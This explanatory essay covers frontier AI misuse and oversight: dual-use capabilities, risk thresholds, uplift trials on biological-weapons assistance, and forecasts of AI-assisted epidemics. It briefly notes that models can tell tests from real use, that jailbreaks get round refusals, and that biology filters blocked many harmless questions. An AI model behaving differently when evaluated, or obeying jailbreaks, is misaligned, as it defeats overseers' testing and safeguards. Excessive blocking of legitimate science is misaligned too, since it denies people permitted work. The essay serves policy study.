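# Misuse of highly capable frontier AI models and the case for stricter oversight of them

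## Frontier models, dual use and expected harm

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and code, answering scientific questions, and operating a computer. Most earlier AI systems did one job each. Developers build a general-purpose model by deep learning, in which they feed enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a training procedure changes these until the network predicts the data well. Programmers do not write the individual skills into the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

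Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A model that helps a chemist plan an experiment or a company find security flaws in its software might also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's network. Misuse means harm that a person causes on purpose with a model's help, as opposed to harm from a model's own unintended actions. Many developers and lawmakers have concluded that frontier models need stricter oversight than smaller ones because the expected harm from their misuse is larger.

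### Where the frontier lies

There is no single accepted definition of a frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, similarly include models no more than a year behind the state of the art. They measure the gap by capability rather than computing power or spending, because capability bears more directly on risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) also defines frontier models by capability, with no threshold for size or computing power, but includes specialised models as well as general ones.

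Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the question for two policy research centres, pointed out that "frontier" has two meanings that diverge over time. It can mean the cutting edge, which moves, or any model above a fixed level of riskiness. A model that can give real help with a weapon can still do so two years later, but under the first meaning it will have dropped out of the regulated class. Under the second it remains, and the class grows every year until it includes models far behind the best. Toner and Fist preferred the first meaning for regulation because governments know least about the newest models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper behind much of the later debate, uses the second. It defines a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

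### Why developers cannot simply leave the dangerous part out

A dual-use ability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For some abilities, it looks close to impossible to build a model that can do only the beneficial part. Finding security flaws, for example, is part of understanding code, so a model that could not recognise them would be a poor programmer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with striking hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the company had not explicitly trained the model for this. The ability followed from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws.

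Biology is less clear-cut, because some of the danger there lies in particular facts. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on an ordinary collection of text. For others, they first filtered out documents that touched on risky biology, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total under the stricter filter. The filtered models did much worse on a test of knowledge related to biological threats and no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about risky biology. The more elaborate filter used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

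That is a counterexample to the claim that nothing can be removed. But the same experiments showed that the filtered models could use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering had removed facts but left the general skill of working with them. The models were also small and, by design, not competitive with the best of their size, so the result may not carry over unchanged to a frontier model that can search the web and reason for hours.

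Removing knowledge after training has a different problem, which *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Hazardous and benign science share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so a change meant for one spreads through the shared weights and damages the other. Some researchers have therefore turned from deleting an ability to controlling who gets it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a filtered model for the public and a full one for trusted users. The developer could train the dual-use material back in at reasonable cost, but an adversary would find this expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses another technique, which confines the sensitive knowledge to a small set of parameters during training so that the developer can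 remove them from the public version. Both approaches preserve the dangerous ability but limit who has access to it, and regulators can make rules about that access.

### The kinds of misuse that get special treatment

Companies have settled on a short list. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), every member's safety policy covers at least two of three areas, and two of those areas are mainly about misuse:

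- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, usually shortened to CBRN, where the worry is that a model lets people with few resources do what only well-resourced groups could do before;
- advanced cyberattacks, above all on critical infrastructure.

The third area, dangerous autonomous behaviour by the model, is not misuse. The EU's list is longer. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU rules require providers of the riskiest models to always consider CBRN threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anderljung and colleagues also listed persuasive, individually tailored disinformation in 2023, but most company policies do not include it.

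According to the Frontier Model Forum, the risks that belong on such a list share four features. The model increases the danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible. The damage could be severe and large in scale, which developers tend to define as harm to many people or economic losses in the tens of billions of dollars. There is a credible route to that damage, even if it is an unlikely one. The damage could also happen fast or be irreversible, so there may be no time to react once it begins.

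Most of the harm that people now do with AI lacks one or more of these features. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent as well-documented uses, though there is little systematic data on how common they are. None of these uses requires a frontier model. In December 2018 the chipmaker NVIDIA published StyleGAN, a narrow model that can only generate photorealistic faces. It released the model openly two months later, and within the year investigators had found its faces on fake social media accounts. A rule confined to the most capable models would not have covered StyleGAN and would not cover most deepfakes today. Toner and Fist similarly argue that discrimination and disinformation do not arise mainly from the most advanced systems.

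Another reason to leave such harms to other law is that fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses, and a single case, however cruel to its victim, leaves society able to investigate, compensate and adjust. The World Internet Conference similarly recommends prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and tests before release where consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. This division is awkward because the special tier mostly covers harms that have yet to happen at the scale that justifies it, while leaving out most of the harms that people already suffer in large numbers.

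### The argument of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, from research institutes, universities, a law firm and several AI companies. They did not think any 2023 model could yet do severe harm to public safety, but they argued that the next generation might, and that three problems made it unwise to wait and see. By 2025 that possibility looked less speculative. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

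Developers can't fully predict what a new model will be able to do. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more data and computing power, but individual skills can appear abruptly. Anderljung and colleagues cite arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Other researchers dispute whether these jumps are real or a product of how people measure them. Either way, a model's abilities can also grow after release. Users discovered that a model solves harder problems if told to reason step by step, and access to a calculator or a search engine extends what it can do without any change to its weights. Tests at launch therefore cover only part of what a model will be able to do.

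The proposed answer was repeated testing with outside scrutiny. Developers would assess a model for dangerous abilities during training and immediately afterwards, and would give independent experts enough access and time to try to elicit those abilities. After release, developers would repeat a lighter version regularly, for example every three months. Regulators would get the power to see what developers were doing, through disclosure duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers.

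The second problem is that a developer who knows what a model can do may still fail to prevent its misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but determined users have found ways around the refusals. Often the request itself does not reveal the harm. The same fluent text could serve a company's internal newsletter or a propaganda campaign, and the developer cannot see which. The paper therefore proposed release rules that tighten as the assessed risk rises. A model with no severe risk would face no extra restrictions. A model whose assessment was inconclusive would be released under close monitoring, perhaps for a year. If some uses proved dangerous, the developer would check customers' identities, prohibit certain applications and monitor use. If the danger was severe and no safeguard could contain it, the developer would not release the model and would keep it secure.

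The third problem is proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one cost very little, so many more people could misuse a frontier model than could build one. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Abilities can spread through theft, open release or imitation, and a regulator who licenses the original developer has no control over whoever obtains a copy. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted strong security against theft, starting before release. They valued open release of models in general but asked developers not to release frontier models openly until they could show that doing so was safe.

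To enforce all this, they described increasingly strict measures, from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority with the power to fine, to a government licence for deploying a frontier model and possibly for developing one. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it could be disproportionate for the models of the day. They also listed the risks of regulation: slower innovation, power concentrated in the licensed companies, abuse by governments, and regulators who come to serve the industry they oversee. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a short summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that readers had reason to suspect bias because there were co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and they called this suspicion healthy.

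The three problems make a good case against relying only on rules for particular sectors, such as banking or medicine. Those rules would all miss a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw, used by someone whom no sector regulator supervises. But the problems leave open how much harm is at stake and whether it is enough to justify the oversight.

### Expected harm

The usual way to reason about this is to multiply. For any one kind of misuse over a year:

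**expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

Adding up the results for each kind of misuse gives the total expected harm. The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act, similarly defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*.

A more capable model can raise each factor:

- **Attempts.** Some people who would like to do harm never try, because they lack the skill and know it. A patient tutor, or an agent that does the technical work itself, changes that calculation, and in cyberattacks software can also make many attempts cheaply.
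- **Chance of success.** A plan that used to fail at a step the attacker did not understand may now get past it.
- **Harm per success.** With better help an attacker may produce a worse weapon than the known ones, or disrupt several critical systems at the same time.

In a hypothetical case where ten groups a year attempt an attack, one attempt in a hundred succeeds and each success kills 1,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Because the factors multiply, a model that doubled all three would raise the toll to 800. In the original case, the deaths would fall in about one year in ten, so several years without a successful attack would be only weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

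The factors are not independent. If a model leads 90 novices to make attempts alongside the ten original groups, and each novice has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the average chance of success drops from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, but the expected number of successes nearly doubles, from 0.10 to 0.19 a year. Someone who looked only at the failure rate would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen. The same models can also help to find and fix software flaws or develop vaccines, which lowers the second and third factors. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers from such models in the long run, though possibly not in the first years.

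In practice, hardly anyone runs this calculation with confidence. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that a limit on likelihood and severity would measure risk directly, but that the estimates are too uncertain to apply reliably. Forecasters have still tried to make numerical estimates of the risk of AI-assisted epidemics. Companies mostly use a proxy instead, which in biology is whether a model substantially helps a non-expert.

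### Uplift and marginal risk

That proxy is a form of uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with the tools otherwise available. For example, a beginner might get two in ten soufflés to rise with a cookbook and internet videos, and six in ten with an experienced chef on the phone. The chef's uplift is four in ten, because two would have risen anyway.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and other models already make possible. It equals expected harm with the model minus expected harm without it. If ten shops in a town already sell kitchen knives, an eleventh adds almost no danger, since anyone who wanted a knife could already buy one. Anderljung and colleagues apply this idea in proposing that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to it significantly increases risk beyond the level that would exist without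 the model.

Both measures depend on the baseline against which a model is compared. Some companies use the online resources available in a fixed year, others use whatever is available now, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that it would help to agree on how much uplift counts as "significant". A fixed baseline gives a stable standard, but it may hold back a careful developer while a careless rival offers the same help. A moving baseline avoids that problem but can let risk accumulate. If each company compares its new model with a rival's last one, every release passes because it adds only a little risk, and after ten releases the total risk has risen a lot without anyone deciding to allow the whole increase. The Forum calls this "risk creep" and regards the choice of baseline as unresolved.

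### When a separate tier is worth having

A high expected harm does not by itself justify special rules. What matters is how much of the harm the rules would prevent:

**harm without the tier − harm with the tier > cost of the tier**

Stricter oversight adds paperwork and also hinders legitimate work. Safeguards that stop a poisoner also turn away some toxicologists, and delays can keep a useful model from people who would use it for defense. Anderljung and colleagues concede that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI hinders some good ones. Rules also prevent little harm if attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, however dangerous the regulated model is.

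A tier can pass this test and leave other developers alone only if the harm is concentrated in a few models. That is plausible because training is expensive. In their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues expected their rules to reach only a handful of well-resourced companies. But they also accepted that if millions of people could build such models, regulators should focus instead on how people use them and on protection against dangerous uses. Narrow models already weaken this assumption, because a specialised biological or chemical tool can be dangerous while far from the general frontier. Anderljung and colleagues left these to more targeted law. The European Commission likewise allows that some models below the state of the art may pose large-scale risks, for instance through their reach or the software built around them. It matters even more how quickly frontier abilities appear in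 models that anyone can download, because each ability that does so weakens the case for rules aimed at a few companies.

The other assumption is that regulators can tell in advance which models belong in the tier. Rules on training have to apply before a model exists to be tested, so lawmakers have relied on proxies, mainly the amount of computation used in training. Testing the finished model is more direct, but Bengio and colleagues found that test results before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world, and that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Less certain selection will more often burden a harmless model or miss a dangerous one.

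The more a government demands of the companies it selects, the more certain it needs to be about the risk from their models. A licence requirement that can block a release imposes a heavy burden if the model turns out to be harmless, whereas a duty to register the model and report test results imposes a light one. Toner and Fist recommended starting with such reporting, partly because regulators lacked the expertise and agreed methods to enforce stricter rules, and partly because the reports would help regulators judge later whether those rules were worthwhile.

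## Help with biological weapons: what trials have measured

Biological weapons are the misuse that developers fear most, mainly because a single successful attack could do so much harm. A bomb or a poison injures the people near it, but an infectious virus copies itself and can reach other countries without further help from whoever released it, and nobody can call it back. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave *TIME* the examples of COVID and a more dangerous version of the flu (Perrigo, 2025).

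Few people have the skills to make a biological weapon, and that scarcity protects everyone else. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that models could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats. Several groups have tried to measure how much models help in controlled studies.

### Knowing and doing

Someone who has read a laboratory procedure may still be unable to carry it out. Cells die for reasons that a beginner cannot see, and written instructions leave out much that an experienced worker does by habit. Researchers call this missing skill and intuition tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. If a lack of tacit knowledge stops most would-be attackers, a model that supplies only text will not help them much, however well it does in exams.

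In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four other scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with a supervisor or weeks without one, weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure in the right order, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual covers. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but think the simplest routes to harm do not require it. They also point out that 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international competition in engineering biology each year.

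Those students mostly learn in equipped laboratories with someone to ask, so their success shows that people can teach the skills, but it is weaker evidence that a person working alone would learn them.

### The early null results

The first controlled studies involved no laboratory work. In January 2024 OpenAI reported on 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students, who answered questions about creating a biological threat. Some had GPT-4 and the internet, and others had only the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 points for the students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as at most a mild uplift and not statistically significant. Also in 2024, RAND, an American policy research organisation, published an exercise in which teams planned an attack.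 It found no significant difference in viability between plans written with and without a model.

Neither result is strong evidence about current models. Both studies graded written work, and the models they tested are now several generations old. RAND's teams also used public versions that sometimes refused to help, so RAND's null result is partly a measure of the models' safeguards. OpenAI gave its participants a research version with fewer restrictions.

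### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial led by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The team recruited 153 adults from the Boston area. Four fifths were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

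For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend a four-hour session each weekday. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory rebuilds a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The team used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Staff gave everyone safety training and four hours of practice with AI, but no laboratory instruction. Participants received a goal for each task and had to work out the method and materials themselves. They could try as often as they liked.

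The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, as well as GPT-5 once it came out in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. For the other group, the team blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The staff who graded samples did not know which group had produced them.

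The team registered its main outcome in advance: completing all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to AI as the one observed, if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call an effect significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

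The AI group did worse on the main outcome by one person. This null result is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. With a success rate as low as the internet group's, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

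Most of the secondary results favour AI. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is only suggestive. The top of the range is perhaps more useful than the middle, because it makes a very large uplift unlikely for those users with those models.

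About one novice in fifteen in the internet group completed the core tasks in eight weeks using only search engines, videos and other online material. That is too many for a lack of tacit knowledge to be a dependable defence. However, the team supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. A person starting from nothing would not have these advantages.

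### Why the models helped so little

Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models most did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost some confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

One explanation is that people cannot learn hands-on laboratory skills from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND study of the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, which begins with planning that a person can do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most appeared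 to have failed at the lab work.

The notebooks show that many participants asked for several options, which included the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 worked with the wrong materials and four more with the wrong method. Of the other 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. The bad advice had often come from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

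At a 41 per cent success rate, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who recognise a good plan may also be better at lab work, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Even so, a substantial part of the failure that observers had attributed to poor manual skill came from wrong answers, and models have since become better at answering.

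### Written tests and computer tasks

Tests that the models take alone show most clearly how much better they have become. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions, many about why an experiment has gone wrong. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. In April 2026 SecureBio gave the test to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 per cent and beat every expert who had taken it. The comparison is rough because each expert answers only some of the questions, and GPT-5.5 still got nearly half of the test wrong. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes a test built from changes that scientists had to make before a published procedure would work in their own laboratory. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2 per cent.

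People with a model also do much better on computer tasks than they did in the lab. In a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, novices worked through eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, which means they failed to use much of the models' ability.

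Trained people may be better able to use a model's help. For the system card (the document of test results that accompanies a model) of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared PhD biologists who planned a catastrophic biological scenario with and without its models. The average score was 0.64 out of 1 with the models and 0.37 without them, although the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. In a beneficial example, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a standard DNA procedure 79 times as efficient. This shows that a model's ideas can work in the lab when competent people carry them out, although it was not an uplift trial.

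### Fast tests and slow trials

Written tests may overstate the danger. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions, in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Test scores also seem to have misled people about the trial's likely result. Specialists and skilled forecasters expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Both forecasts were much too high, and the expected gap between the groups did not appear. A researcher who helped to run the trial reports in a METR post that several people lowered their estimates of current risk as a result.

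Trials lag behind the models they test. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Companies typically release a model days or a few weeks after finishing it. Money is less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading written test and $2.9 million for another.

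The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 high test scores did not translate into much practical help for beginners. It is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because the problems came partly from bad advice that newer models do not give. Test scores alone do not show how much uplift the newer models provide either, since users still have to ask the right questions and do the physical work themselves. The uplift to novices has probably grown since 2025, but the published trials do not establish by how much.

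The trial was also limited to beginners, who have the most to learn. A model might be more dangerous when used by a small team of trained biologists who lack one speciality, but METR expects trials with such teams to be considerably harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success at something new is hard to define in advance.

METR therefore suggests running a large trial about twice a year to check the quicker tests, which companies would still run on every release. Under this plan, a model that is more helpful than its developer thought would pose extra risk for some months before a trial revealed it. The developer could then tighten the safeguards if the model runs only on the company's own servers, but nobody can do that for a model whose weights are already public.

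How long to wait for better evidence depends on how harmful it would be to miss a real danger or to raise a false alarm. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a newsletter on biology and security, argues for acting early because missing a real danger would be vastly more harmful. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further, arguing that models could already guide a motivated user towards a weapon. The laboratory trial doesn't support that claim for beginners, but it was too small to refute it.

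### Acting before the evidence was in

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, five weeks before the trial began, so it had to decide how to release the model before any of this evidence was available. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to hold back certain models until it had strong enough safeguards. Kaplan told Perrigo that in internal tests Opus 4 had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. The model's *System card* gives the formal reason for the decision: Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 offered enough help to require stronger protections, known as ASL-3, under the policy. It therefore released the model with those protections, which included classifiers to block dangerous exchanges about weapons and tighter security against theft of the weights.

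In July 2025, OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run code, as "High" in biology under its own safety policy. That rating is for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was acting as a precaution.

Both companies had in effect reversed the burden of proof. The trial later included Opus 4 with its classifiers off and found no significant uplift on the main outcome. That result doesn't prove the protections were unnecessary, because it still allowed for a sizeable effect, and it arrived nine months after the decision. According to METR, building the classifiers probably took teams of engineers months, so a company that began only after a trial had found a danger would have to go without them for those months or delay its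 release.

Biology safeguards have hindered legitimate science. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms. A cut that large suggests that the earlier filter had stopped many harmless questions. After the change, the model still would not help with dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

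### The two thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic now sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity, in Anthropic's view, is what limits the development of novel weapons. The company treats Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, as having reached CB-1. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable public model, had not reached CB-2.

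The lower threshold already affects who can use which version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards, and Anthropic vets them before giving them access.

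It has become harder to judge whether models reach the higher threshold, CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic found that Mythos 5 fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

For Mythos 5.2, the company asked specialists to work with the model on two demanding scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Across the two scenarios, 27 of the 32 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Yet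 no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and at analysis, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

So the case for staying below CB-2 is mostly about judgment, which people have to assess. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the same decision for Mythos 5.1, found that it depended mainly on the model's failure to give experts sound strategic advice and original ideas in trials run by people. Such trials are slow to repeat for every new model, and the outcome could change if a few biologists had a bad day or got better at using the tools. The specialists who worked with Mythos 5.2 also reported operational problems that came from the surrounding software, not necessarily the model, and a determined group might fix those.

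Anthropic has also changed the wording of the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 used to concern help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. By the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it required a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the newer wording appears harder to satisfy. The company would have had more difficulty keeping Mythos 5, which it described a few weeks later as a significant help to well-resourced attackers, below the older threshold.

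Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably does not cross the threshold, because it improves only modestly on its predecessors. But he wants Anthropic to state what score would have changed its decision, and he doubts that a series of small comparisons would identify in advance the model that finally lets someone overcome the remaining weaknesses.

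## Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

The expected harm from AI-assisted epidemics depends on how much a model helps someone trying to make a virus, how many people would try, and how many others would die if one of them succeeded. Laboratory trials can measure only the first, so researchers have asked biologists and skilled forecasters for their best guesses about the other two.

### The 2025 survey

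The largest study of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Then they estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. These are some of the experts' medians:

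| Assumption | Probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. The last row combines three safeguards: frontier models stay proprietary, developers protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The reduction therefore can't all be attributed to AI oversight. The estimate also assumes that nobody can download an equally capable model.

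In the second and third rows, the median forecast is slightly lower for a world where half of non-experts can make a virus than for one where a model does well in a test, even though the first sounds more dangerous. Differences of a quarter of a percentage point between these forecasts are probably not meaningful.

Most respondents expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A later survey suggests that the risk has not risen to 1.5 per cent as a result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put almost the same question to 77 forecasters after o3 had passed the test, and the median was again 0.3 per cent. The panel was different, and some of its members may not have known about o3. Still, if passing the test mattered as much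 as the first panel supposed, the later median should have been higher.

The forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter 1 per cent or more, so the middle half of the forecasts spanned a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters again after the 2025 laboratory trial had found little benefit from AI. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. The estimates also moved closer together, but some of that agreement may be conformity, because the forecasters had by then seen each other's predictions as well as the trial's results.

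### From probability to deaths

Multiplying the survey's medians by the smallest epidemic that counts, 100,000 deaths, gives expected deaths per year:

- baseline: 0.3% × 100,000 = 300
- with the assumed AI ability: 1.5% × 100,000 = 1,500
- increase: 1,200

If both probabilities are ten times too high, the figures become 30 and 150, and the increase is 120. These figures are calculated from forecasters' opinions, not from measurements, and a tenfold error is well within the range of the forecasters' disagreement.

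The size of the epidemic matters just as much. Assuming an average of 2.5 million deaths instead of the minimum would raise the increase from 1,200 to 30,000. The tested ability may also not account for all of the increase, because a forecaster who imagines AI passing a hard test early may also imagine faster progress in general and raise the estimate for that reason.

### Building an estimate from its parts

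A single overall guess does not show where two forecasters disagree. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), therefore divided the problem into six inputs. He considered only attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic:

1. the number of people with enough education and money to attempt it: about 150,000 biologists with laboratory doctorates, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others;
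2. the share of each group who could make a virus in a laboratory: about 20, 1 and 0.1 per cent;
3. the share who would get past law enforcement and other obstacles;
4. the share who would try in a given year: 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 per million;
5. the chance that a release causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths: about 20 per cent;
6. the deaths to expect from such an epidemic: about 2.5 million.

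Righetti gave each input a range and ran a simulation that drew from those ranges many times. The median results were a 0.15 per cent chance of such an epidemic each year and 2,000 expected deaths a year. The 90 per cent range for the annual chance was 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. Because the results are medians of a simulation, they differ somewhat from the product of the central inputs.

He then assumed that AI would enable an extra ten in every hundred science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would help them write attack plans that security specialists rated satisfactory. These assumptions raised the number of capable people from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly probability to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths to 14,000, with a range from 1,200 to 305,000. If AI or other tools also helped to discover new viruses, expected deaths were about 52,000. These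 figures leave out new safeguards. No published trial has shown help on the scale he assumed, and the 2025 laboratory trial found nothing close to it on much simpler work.

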